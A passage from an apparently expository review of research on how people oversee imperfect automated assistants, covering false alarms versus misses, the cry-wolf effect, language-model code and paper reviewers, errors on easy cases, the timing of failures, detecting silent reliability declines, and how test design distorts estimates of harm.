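(The no-alarm response time is for the corresponding failures. The paper's text gives the first two tracking figures the other way round, which contradicts its own conclusion that the perfect alarm may have helped.)

Misses reduced only participants' reliance on the alarm's silence. Participants with the miss-prone alarm tracked worse than those with the perfect alarm, presumably because they were watching the gauge, but they responded to alerts just as fast. False alarms seemed to reduce both reliance on silence and responsiveness to alerts. Participants whose alarm gave false alarms took four times as long as the perfect-alarm group to respond to true alerts, and they tracked worse even though they could have trusted the silence completely.

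The two alarms also led to opposite kinds of wrong decision. With the alarm prone to false alarms, participants went along with 35% of the false alarms (about 11 of 32) and rejected about 3 of the 40 true alerts. With the miss-prone alarm, they accepted the alarm's silence on only 5% of its misses (about 2 of 32), but reported a failure on 18% of the trials where it was correctly silent (about 7 of 40). At these rates, the first group made about 15 wrong decisions in 80 trials, mostly through misuse, and the second made about 9, mostly through disuse.

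Other evidence supports the finding that misses affect only how much people rely on an alarm's silence. In the four-alarm experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, people with the worst alarm paid extra attention to the gauges only while the alarm was silent.

The evidence that false alarms make people rely less on an alarm's silence is weaker. The false-alarm-prone alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so participants who expected an alert had good reason to look at the gauge in advance, whether or not they trusted the silence. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but noted that looking early should have made responses faster, but responses were slower. They also suggested that the frequent sounds disrupted tracking, or that false alarms damaged trust in general because they are easier to notice than misses.

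Wiczorek and colleagues tested the last of these ideas with 60 students, who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red cue indicated that the digit was present and a green cue that it was absent. The cues produced both false alarms and misses, and feedback after every trial made the two equally easy to notice. Participants responded to the red cue the same way whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time. But when the red cue was right only 75% of the time, they made no use of the green cue, although it was right 90% of the time.

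False alarms damaged trust in the all-clear even when misses were just as visible. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing something more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them doubt an all-clear.

### When more false alarms helped

Another experiment from the same period seems to point the other way. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), had student pilots perform a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. An alert system assisted them but made errors on 20 of every 80 aircraft. For 12 pilots, those errors were 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and for another 12, they were 16 false alarms and 4 misses.

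Pilots who got more false alarms did better at both tasks than the other group. They were more sensitive to conflicts (3.38 versus 1.89) and had a lower average tracking error (245 versus 274).

The main difference from Dixon and colleagues' experiment is probably how often the alerts were true. When pilots used the simple on-off alert, moving from a 1:1 to a 4:1 ratio lowered the share of alerts that were true only from 78% to 72%, and raised the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, only 56% of the alerts from the false-alarm-prone system were true. The number of interruptions cannot explain the different results, because the pilots received slightly more than one false alarm a minute and Dixon's participants received fewer than one.

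The tasks differed too. A conflict between aircraft becomes clearer as they get closer, so a pilot who hesitates after an alert may judge the conflict better. Wickens and Colcombe think this accounts for part of the gain in sensitivity but admit that most of it remains unexplained. They also compared two separate experiments with only 12 pilots in each, so some of the gain may come from differences between the groups.

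They concluded that designers are right to prefer false alarms to misses, but warned against extending this to systems in which most alerts are false. That is a sensible reading of both experiments. Trading misses for false alarms does little harm while most alerts are true, but much more once overseers have to question every alert.

One experiment suggests that people are more sensitive to misses per percentage point of error, but react about equally to misses and false alarms when the increases are measured proportionally. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes the experiment, which was run by Gérard and Manzey. When the share of alerts that were wrong tripled from 10% to 30%, unchecked compliance with alerts fell by about 25%. Reliance on silence fell by a similar amount when the share of silences that were wrong rose three and a half times, from 2% to 7%.

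### Following without checking

Schuler and Yang, in *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors* (2022), combined results from eight studies to find out how often people follow an assistant without checking. Participants, who all had another task to do at the same time, complied with an average of 45% of alerts and relied on an average of 64% of silences without checking. The gap doesn't prove that people are more suspicious of alerts, because alerts may have been wrong more often than silences in these studies.

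Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence both rose with the assistant's accuracy. Compliance rose 0.82 percentage points for each extra point of positive predictive value, and reliance rose 0.89 points for each extra point of negative predictive value. When Schuler later expanded the analysis to 22 studies, the increases were 0.74 and 0.89 points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

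The 2022 analysis included only participants who did not access the raw data, so it can't show how well people judge an alert once they look at the evidence behind it.

Schuler and Yang point out that slopes close to one resemble probability matching, as the caseworkers' behaviour did. If 70% of alerts are true, a person who matches will act on about 70% of them. If the person can't tell true alerts from false ones, they will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, compared with 70% if they acted on every alert.

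When the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, the best policy is still all or nothing. Let *v* be the positive predictive value, *L* the loss from ignoring a true alert and *C* the loss from acting on a false one. Acting on an alert is better than ignoring it when

*v* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If ignoring a true alert does nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, the overseer should act on every alert when more than 10% are true, and on none when fewer are. Ideal compliance therefore jumps from 0% to 100% at that threshold instead of rising gradually with predictive value (the share of alerts that are true).

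But a sloping average doesn't prove that individuals match. The average would be 70% if everyone followed 70% of alarms, but also if 70% of people followed every alarm and the rest followed none. Schuler reports that in experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014), most participants who had no way to check alarms either followed or ignored at least 90% of them. The slopes in the meta-analysis may therefore come partly from some people following almost every alarm and others following almost none.

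The ability to check adds a third option. Suppose a check costs *k* and always reveals the truth. Acting on an alert unchecked loses (1 − *v*)*C* on average, and ignoring it loses *vL*. Checking is best when it costs less than either, which means that

*k* ÷ *L* < *v* < 1 − *k* ÷ *C*.

If checking an alert takes 2 minutes, acting on a false alert wastes 20 minutes, and ignoring a true one wastes 200 minutes, then the overseer should check every alert when between 1% and 90% of them are true. Checking only a random subset would be a mistake, as would matching the response rate to the share of alerts that are true.

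### Why alerts about rare problems are mostly false

As the mammogram example showed, most alerts can be false just because the problem is rare. Schuler tested how people adapt to this by having 125 students play drone operators. They did a tracking task and looked for people in images, helped by a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Only the share of trials with a threat (the base rate) differed between groups. Participants could switch screens to check the images and received feedback after every trial. The last four columns show what they did in the final quarter of the experiment.

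| Base rate | Alerts that were true | Silences that were right | Alerts followed unchecked | Alerts ignored unchecked | Alerts checked | Silences accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 96% | 6% | 36% | 59% | 66% |
| 20% | 33% | 92% | 18% | 28% | 54% | 62% |
| 30% | 46% | 87% | 29% | 5% | 65% | 33% |
| 40% | 57% | 82% | 53% | 7% | 40% | 61% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% | 54% | 2% | 44% | 40% |

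When threats were rarest, the share of alerts that people ignored without looking rose from 8% in the first quarter to 36% in the last. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It was a sensible adaptation here, because participants who missed a threat only missed out on five points, while checking lowered their tracking score by about four. The same habit could be disastrous where a missed problem can injure someone.

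The group with the most false alarms also accepted silence most often, so false alarms don't always make people distrust silence. But silence was most accurate in this group, which may have offset any general loss of trust.

Real problems are often very rare. Suppose one case in 1,000 contains a problem and a detector has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 cases, it will find 99 of the 100 problems and raise 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alerts will be true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, the same as the rate of problems.

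The detector has reduced the number of cases to inspect from 100,000 to 1,098 and missed only one problem, but an overseer who sees ten false alerts for every true one may conclude that it is poor. The right response is to expect most alerts to be false and check them anyway, provided that the effort of a check is small compared with the harm from a miss. This is hard to keep up. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them, but a heavier workload led them to ignore alarms again.

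### Language models as reviewers

Language models now review code, documents and scientific papers, and people decide which of their comments to act on. Comments serve as alerts in this setting, and a passage without one counts as silence. No published experiment appears to have compared two language-model reviewers with the same error rate, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. There also seem to be no experiments on insurance or benefits claims. Most of the available evidence concerns one kind of error at a time.

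Different comments from the same reviewer can deserve very different levels of trust. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the problems that AI systems flagged in papers without planted errors. For the leading systems, the panel found 3% of general comments clearly false, compared with 30% of comments on the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. An ideal author would check the mathematical comments carefully and take the others seriously. But people in the alarm experiments seem to have generalised from alerts to silence. If authors similarly generalise from mathematical comments to the rest, false claims about equations could lead them to dismiss good advice on other topics.

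Reducing false alarms does not necessarily make the remaining alerts more trustworthy. In the same audit, a more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false comments on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9. It also cut the model's total comments from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

Software developers describe something like the cry-wolf effect. "You get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues," one said in an interview for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025). *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites a finding that developers leave about 60–70% of language models' review comments unresolved. Developers may also ignore comments that are true but trivial, so this figure doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. Developers also complain that comments are incomplete. This was the most frequent problem (54%) in the survey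 in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), ahead of too many comments (39%).

In an older experiment, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from an automated review. Compliance was high, as they kept 89% of the issues the language model had raised. They also concentrated on the places it had flagged, so they may have taken the absence of flags elsewhere as a sign that the code was fine and overlooked problems there.

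*EduPanel* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, experts checked a language model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 51% of the false positives that the researchers had planted and 40% of the false negatives, and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. But the experts always saw a rating, so the study probably understates how often people overlook errors when there is no output to examine. The experts also rarely changed their own ratings after noticing an error.

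Studies define false alarms and misses differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) uses "false positive" for an error in an application that the system fails to detect, which most researchers would call a miss.

It can even be unclear whether a language model has raised an alert. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models on code changes that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model approved 28 wrong changes but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. An overseer who read only the verdicts would count these 16 as misses, even though the full reviews contained a warning.

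A missing output is ambiguous too, because it may mean that the assistant found no problem or that it could not tell. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who used a diagnostic AI system that could withhold doubtful predictions. On cases where the system's prediction was wrong, clinicians were right 63% of the time when working alone, 53% when they saw the prediction and 62% when the system could withhold it. Withholding predictions prevented most of the errors that wrong predictions caused, but it also made clinicians miss more diagnoses, possibly because some took a missing prediction to mean that the system had found no problem.

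## Does it matter which cases the errors fall on, and when?

Two assistants can make the same number of errors, with the same mix of false alarms and misses, and still affect overseers differently because the errors fall on different cases or come at different times. Errors on easy cases tend to damage people's opinion of an assistant most, although these are the errors overseers are best placed to catch. The timing of errors affects how well overseers monitor an assistant, and people who have already seen it fail are less likely to accept its next error.

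### Errors on easy cases

People tend to infer what an automated system can detect from what they can see themselves, as Müller explains in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). An assistant that misses something obvious therefore looks incompetent, and an overseer may assume that it does even worse on cases that people find hard. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) observed this in people who searched for targets with an automated aid. Participants whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less, disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and performed worse overall than participants whose aid failed only on difficult trials. The aid's misses and false alarms had similar effects.

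The assumption is reasonable for a human colleague but can be badly wrong for a machine. Suppose an overseer working alone gets 95% of 50 easy cases and 60% of 50 hard cases right. Two assistants each make 10 errors on these 100 cases, one only on the hard cases and the other only on the easy ones. The table shows how many final decisions would be wrong on average.

| What the overseer does | Assistant fails on hard cases | Assistant fails on easy cases |
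|---|---|---|
| Always follows the assistant | 10 | 10 |
| Follows it only on the type of case where it is more accurate than they are | 10 | 2.5 |
| Never follows it | 22.5 | 22.5 |

The assistant that fails on easy cases could be the more useful of the two, because it can help the overseer with the hard cases. But an overseer who stops trusting it because of its failures on easy cases loses its perfect advice on hard ones and makes nine times as many errors as necessary.

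The example assumes that the overseer works out their own answer to the easy cases. The caseworkers often did not, since wrong suggestions led them to get wrong most of the easy cases they would have got right alone. Wrong advice did less harm in an experiment by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), reported in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with help from an aid that was right either 82% or 50% of the time. They were less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, by 8 percentage points on difficult shapes and 4 points on easy ones. The students could see at a glance when advice on an easy shape was wrong, while a caseworker has to remember a rule to spot an error.

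The 8-point figure probably understates how much wrong advice misled people. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students for scoring below 50% on difficult shapes when the more reliable aid was wrong, reasoning that they had not engaged with the task. But these students may have been the ones who followed the aid most closely.

Task difficulty can affect reliance in two opposite ways, according to *Transparent systems, opaque results*. People depend more on an assistant when a task seems hard, sometimes even when they would do better alone. But the assistant makes more errors on hard tasks, and people who notice those errors may trust it less.

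### Which errors people judge most harshly

Müller tested whether people forgive an AI system for errors that a human might also make. In one experiment, 33 participants viewed 48 image sequences from railway tracks and saw which people an AI system had supposedly detected in them. Müller had actually created the detections by hand. The participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

Ratings averaged 95.0 when the system detected everyone. They fell to 66.2 when it missed someone relatively hard to see, such as a person far away or partly hidden, and to 53.9 when it missed someone in plain sight. Obvious misses therefore lowered ratings more, but most of the drop came from missing anyone at all. Even when the missed people were barely visible, the average rating was only about 70.

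The position of the missed person mattered more than their visibility. Among the plausible misses, the average rating was 36.3 when the person was on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 when they were far away and off the tracks. Participants knew that the system only detected people and could not judge danger. A detector that misses a half-hidden person is no worse at detecting people if that person is on the tracks, although it makes sense to worry more about a miss that could kill someone.

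Participants also rated a whole sequence lower than the average of their ratings for its ten images. For implausible misses, the sequence rating was 53.9 and the image average was 69.0. A few errors seem to have weighed heavily in the overall judgement.

These ratings measure opinions of the system, not how many of its errors a driver would catch. Participants saw the original images next to the marked ones and did not have to drive or make decisions. A driver would probably notice a person the system missed most easily if that person was in plain sight. An auditor who marks systems down mainly for implausible misses may therefore favour a system whose errors are harder for drivers to catch.

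### Failures that people can predict

Errors on easy cases had a weaker effect when people were deciding whether to pay for an AI tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment (one with hypotheses published beforehand) with 577 American adults. Each participant first watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five, and the failures were always on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

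Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they would write themselves. A success would earn them $0.50. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and participants paid that price and used the tool only if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, bidders do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. Someone who cares only about average winnings and expects the tool to succeed with probability *p* should bid $0.50 × *p*.

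| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | $0.50 × share of successes seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, but bids fell by only $0.06 from the best tool to the worst, compared with $0.20 in the last column. Participants offered far less for the best tool than its record seemed to justify. This resembles disuse, although participants may have disliked the risk of losing money or doubted their own ability to write good instructions.

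Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw the AI fail on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who saw it fail on hard ones ($0.25). However, the margin of error is wide enough that failures on easy diagrams could have lowered bids by two or three cents more, about as much as two extra failures did. Failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' stated expectations of AI significantly more than failures on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

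Anthis and colleagues explain the result using two properties of a tool, which they call alignment and clarity. Alignment is whether the tool fails where people expect it to, and clarity is how certain people are about where it fails. Tools that match expectations are quicker to learn, but people can also learn a strange pattern if it is obvious enough. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic and useless at conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do.

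In this experiment, both patterns were easy to learn. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so all the failures came near one end of the series, and participants saw a summary of the results before they bid. The researchers suggest a further experiment in which failures are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label. They expect such failures to reduce use more than failures on easy diagrams do, but have not yet tested this.

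Their distinction may explain part of the conflict with Madhavan and colleagues' results, but the two experiments also measured different behaviour. Madhavan's participants searched for the targets themselves and could reject the aid's answer on each trial. Participants in the diagram experiment chose whether to use the tool before seeing its output. They had no output to check, so the experiment cannot show whether people catch easy errors more often than hard ones.

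### Constant and changing reliability

Errors can also follow different patterns over time. In an experiment reported in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored four gauges. In each ten-minute block, 16 malfunctions occurred. The system fixed most of them, and participants had to notice and fix the rest. They knew the system was not completely reliable.

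For some participants, the system dealt with the same number of malfunctions in every block, either 14 of the 16 (87.5%) or 9 of the 16 (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with the alternating system detected over 80% of the malfunctions it missed after the fourth block, while the detection rate for those with constant reliability stayed low. Both conditions had an average reliability of about 72%, so a difference in the total number of failures cannot explain the result.

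Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that people form an early opinion of a system that always behaves the same way and then stop questioning that opinion, while changes keep them alert. In the last 20 minutes, the automated system stopped working altogether. Participants used to constant reliability then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other participants.

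Whether the constant level of reliability was high or low made no significant difference. This is surprising, because participants with the less reliable system had seven failures in each block instead of two. In Onnasch and colleagues' later experiment with four alarms, people caught a smaller share of an alarm's misses when the alarm was more reliable. The earlier experiment was small, so it could easily have failed to detect such a difference.

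*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a 1993 journal article, reports two experiments on the same question. The disadvantage of constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability changed or not. Constant reliability therefore seems to be a problem mainly for people who can shift their attention to other work.

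These results don't mean designers should make an assistant worse from time to time. The systems compared had the same average reliability, whereas an assistant that is always at its best would make fewer errors for people to catch.

### The first failure

The first error after a run of correct advice tests overseers severely because they have not yet seen the assistant be wrong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) studied how people respond to such an error. In the study, 88 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault and offered to repair it. Students could check the diagnosis by opening a few instrument readings, each visible for ten seconds.

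Every student eventually received a wrong diagnosis, after either 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. Half had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

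One earlier failure cut the share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. The length of the run of correct answers had no significant effect, which counts against the idea that each correct answer makes people a little more careless. But only 11 students accepted the wrong diagnosis, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The share of people who accept wrong advice also varies greatly between experiments. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier ones with a similar task, in which it was 21% and 75%.

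Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they continued to check its diagnoses more than students who had seen no failure. Over the long session, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had seen no failure.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of these five could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low. The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log of which records an overseer opened would therefore overstate how much the overseer had checked.

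### Early and late errors

In Manzey and colleagues' study, students who saw the early failure also saw one more error than the others, so the effect of an early error can't be separated from the effect of an extra one. Studies that changed an assistant's reliability over time better isolate the effect of timing, but most of them measured opinions rather than behavior. In one pair of experiments, trust fell when reliability declined from 100% to 50%. Trust rose when reliability improved from 70% to 100%, but fell when reliability started at 50% and improved, so a bad start may be hard to overcome.

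People may react more strongly to later errors if the assistant performs well at first. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Pop and colleagues in which people searched simulated X-ray images with an aid that was either 80% reliable throughout or started at 100% or 60% and then changed to 80%. People adjusted their estimates of the aid's reliability when it changed, and those with high expectations of automation were more sensitive to the changes.

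Late errors may also go unnoticed because people check less as they gain experience. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students a tracking and threat-detection task like the one in Schuler's drone experiment. The students had an aid that was right on 80 of 100 trials.

| | Trials 1–25 | Trials 76–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts followed without looking | 29% | 54% |
| Silences accepted without looking | 44% | 65% |
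| Tracking score | 156 | 202 |
| Threat detection score | 102 | 99 |

Because students had to switch screens to see a threat, a missed threat probably had about a 44% chance of going unchecked early on and 65% near the end. However, their detection scores hardly changed and their tracking improved, so checking less was a sensible adjustment in this task.

Students varied widely around the averages. The number who accepted more than 90% of silences without looking rose from 8 to 20. By the end, about as many students followed nearly every alert without looking as followed almost none that way. Schuler and Yang describe the second group as having discarded the aid, but their measure does not distinguish a student who carefully checked every alert from one who ignored every alert.

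### Learning which assistant to trust

Overseers may also receive good and bad advice in no particular order. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, students used an 82% reliable aid in one session and a 50% reliable aid in another. With only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing. Students seem to have learned this, because their accuracy with the 50% reliable aid did not differ significantly between trials when it was right and trials when it was wrong. With the 82% reliable aid, they were more accurate when it was right.

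In a second experiment, another 36 students saw both aids in random order, mixed with trials without advice. Each aid had its own cartoon figure, so students could still tell them apart. This time, wrong advice lowered accuracy on difficult shapes, and the researchers reported no sign that the effect depended on which aid gave the advice. Students still did better overall with the more reliable aid, which gave them more correct advice.

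Zhang and colleagues suggest that students judged each piece of advice separately instead of learning how reliable each aid was. The comparison is indirect, because different people took part in the two experiments. If the suggestion is right, learning when to trust a language model could be harder still, because its reliability may vary from one topic to the next and users have no cue, such as a cartoon figure, to tell them which level applies.

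### Noticing a silent decline

An assistant can also get worse without anyone telling its users. The experiment reanalysed in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* tested how large a decline has to be before people report it. Participants used an aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches and learned its normal reliability over at least 60 practice trials. They then checked another 100 of its outputs and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

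The table shows how large a drop had to be for half of the participants to have reported a decline by a given point.

| Outputs checked | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The experiment included only drops of 0, 5 and 10 points, so the other values come from a fitted curve. According to that curve, half of the participants would report a 10-point drop after about 40 outputs. A 5-point drop would take about 70 outputs if the aid had started at 75% and about 90 if it had started at 90%. In each case, the aid would have made about four more errors than usual by then.

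People sometimes reported a decline when nothing had changed, so the last row doesn't by itself show that a good record makes people worse at noticing a decline. The fitted model gives the following chances that a typical participant would report a decline within 100 outputs.

| Real change in reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5-point drop | 68% | 55% |
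| 10-point drop | 91% | 94% |

Participants with the better aid gave far fewer false reports, and were in fact better at distinguishing a 5-point drop from no change.

Chance is part of what makes a drop in reliability hard to detect. If errors occur independently, an aid that is still 90% reliable makes 13 or more errors in 100 outputs about one time in five, and an aid that has fallen to 85% makes 12 or fewer about one time in four. Even an overseer who noticed every error and knew the original rate exactly would often misjudge, after 100 outputs, whether the aid had become less reliable.

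The rarer the errors, the longer it takes to notice a decline. Suppose an overseer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from *q* to *q′*, with a 5% chance of a false report. The number of outputs they have to check is roughly

*n* = [(1.64√(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.84√(*q′*(1 − *q′*))) ÷ (*q′* − *q*)]².

If the error rate rises from 10% to 15%, the overseer needs about 250 outputs to detect the change. If it doubles from 2% to 4%, they need about 390, and if it doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, about 4,000. These figures assume that the overseer recognises every error in the outputs they check. Someone who checks one output in four waits four times as long.

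Real overseers are likely to take longer than the participants, who knew that the aid's reliability might decline, had just learned its normal level and had to verify every output. A busy overseer may have none of these advantages.

### Stated trust and behaviour

Many of these studies measured opinions, which may not predict what overseers do. Müller cites a finding that errors by an object detector can lower people's performance without lowering their trust in it. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* cites evidence that trust may not predict whether people detect failures, and that a change in an aid's reliability may change neither trust nor dependence. Even an accurate opinion of an aid's reliability may not help people oversee it. Merritt and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates to an aid's changing reliability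 performed better or caught more of its failures.

| Effect | What the researchers measured | Could participants check the assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy cases reduce agreement on hard ones | Trust and behaviour | Yes |
| Implausible misses lower ratings more than plausible ones | Opinion only | They saw the errors but made no decisions |
| Failures on easy diagrams lower expectations, with no clear effect on bids | Opinion and behaviour | No, they chose before seeing any output |
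| People miss more failures when reliability is constant | Behaviour | Yes |
| An earlier failure makes people less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis | Trust and behaviour | Yes |
| People respond alike to good and bad aids that appear in random order | Behaviour | Yes |
| People often fail to report a small decline | Reports of decline | Yes, they had to check every output |

The evidence about timing is therefore more directly relevant to oversight than most of the evidence about difficulty. The study by Madhavan and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that errors on easy cases lead overseers to reject good advice on hard ones. But its participants used a target-detection aid, and it is uncertain whether people who check a language model's answers would react the same way.

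## How does the choice of test cases distort estimates of harm?

Experiments on misuse usually show people far more wrong advice than the assistant would give them at work, because rare errors provide too little data. To estimate an over-reliance rate to within five percentage points, researchers need about 385 responses to wrong outputs. That takes 770 responses in total if half of the outputs are wrong, 7,700 if 5% are wrong, and 38,500 if 1% are wrong. These figures are too low when each participant gives many responses, because one person's responses tend to be alike. In the caseworker experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, the 51 people whose chatbots were at least 96% accurate answered 2,295 questions in total but saw only 49 wrong suggestions.

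Adding errors is a good way to learn how people respond to wrong advice. But the results are misleading as a forecast of real use, where errors are rarer and occur in different cases, and overseers may be less wary.

### Too much wrong advice

Suppose right advice raises people's accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. In a test where half of the advice is wrong, the assistant lowers average accuracy by 5 points (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30). If the same assistant errs on 5% of cases in real use, it raises average accuracy by 17.5 points (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 30). The test makes a helpful assistant look harmful, even though people respond to each piece of advice the same way in both settings.

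With *q* for the error rate, *G* for the gain from right advice and *H* for the harm from wrong advice, the net effect on accuracy is

(1 − *q*)*G* − *qH*.

It is negative when *q* is greater than *G* ÷ (*G* + *H*), which is 40% in this example.

Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment is a real case. Half of the advice that participants saw was wrong, and their accuracy fell slightly. The rates at which participants switched answers imply that right advice was worth about 13 points and wrong advice cost about 16. At the system's true error rate of 14%, the same behaviour would have raised accuracy by about 9 points. (This assumes that participants' first answers were equally accurate whether the advice was right or wrong.)

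The over-reliance rate avoids this problem because researchers calculate it from wrong outputs alone. It still depends on which wrong outputs the test includes and on how wary people have become.

### Errors on unrepresentative cases

Wrong advice tends to do the most damage on easy cases, because it can only spoil an answer the overseer would otherwise have got right. Right advice helps only when the overseer would have been wrong without it, so its benefit tends to be largest on hard cases. The caseworkers' results followed both patterns. A test with too many hard cases can therefore understate the harm from wrong advice and overstate the benefit of right advice, even if a realistic share of the advice is wrong.

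Suppose wrong advice causes a loss of 53 points on easy cases and 8 on hard ones, and the assistant is wrong on 3% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. The table compares two caseloads.

| | 20% easy cases | 80% easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 16.6% | 6.4% |
| Average loss per error | 9.6 points | 24.9 points |
| Loss averaged over all cases | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

In the mostly easy caseload, an average error does about two and a half times as much damage, but errors are about two and a half times less frequent. The two changes cancel because the expected loss is almost the same on an easy case (3% × 53 = 1.59 points) as on a hard one (20% × 8 = 1.6 points). With other numbers, the average loss per case could rise or fall.

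The overall error rate in real use is therefore not enough to predict harm. Suppose researchers test mostly hard cases and find a loss of 9.6 points per error. If they multiply that loss by the 6.4% error rate of a mostly easy caseload, they will predict an average loss of 0.6 points for that caseload, when the true figure is 1.6.

To avoid this mistake, they have to reweight each type of case separately:

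Net effect = Σ *s*[(1 − *q*)*G* − *qH*].

Σ is the sum over all types of case, and *s* is the share of real cases of each type. Each type has its own *q*, *G* and *H*. The experiment provides *G* and *H*, but *s* and *q* have to come from real use.

### Warier participants

The formula assumes that *G* and *H* are the same in real use as in the test. That may be wrong, because people who see many errors can become warier. Recruiters seem to have accepted more wrong recommendations from a better AI, and people with the most reliable alarm caught the smallest share of the malfunctions that the alarm missed. A test in which half of the advice is wrong may therefore underestimate the *H* that the assistant would cause at work, and reweighting by the real error rate does not correct this.

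Wary people also reject more right advice, so the test may understate *G* as well. Suppose that people trust the assistant more when only 5% of its advice is wrong, so that *H* is 50 points instead of 30 and *G* is 25 instead of 20. Reweighting the test results would predict a net gain of 17.5 points, but the true gain would be 21.25. The prediction understates the average loss from wrong advice (1.5 points instead of 2.5), but it understates the average gain from right advice by more (19 points instead of 23.75), because right advice is 19 times as common. If a single accepted error could kill someone, the increase in *H* would matter more than the higher average net gain.

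Reweighting is easier to defend for the caseworkers, who agreed with the chatbot about as often regardless of its accuracy. But they had only 45 questions to form an opinion of it. Someone who used the chatbot for a year, and sometimes learned that a client had lost benefits because of its advice, would have more reason to change how often they followed it.

### The caseworker questions

Gosciak and colleagues wanted questions that were realistic but difficult enough for scores to vary. They took the topics from federal data on errors in SNAP cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and auditors who had checked SNAP cases in two states revised them and confirmed the answers. The government staff who made the original errors have more SNAP training than the caseworkers and deal with fewer programmes. Caseworkers said only about half of the questions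 reflected day-to-day situations, and only 4% of caseworkers were very familiar with the material.

The researchers also controlled how many errors there were and where they appeared. The wrong suggestions came from two real models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and covered 35 of the 89 questions. For most accuracy levels, the researchers added errors three at a time, one each on questions that experts had labelled easy, medium and hard.

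Each choice could move the estimates for all the questions caseworkers answer.

| Choice | Gain from right advice | Harm from each wrong suggestion |
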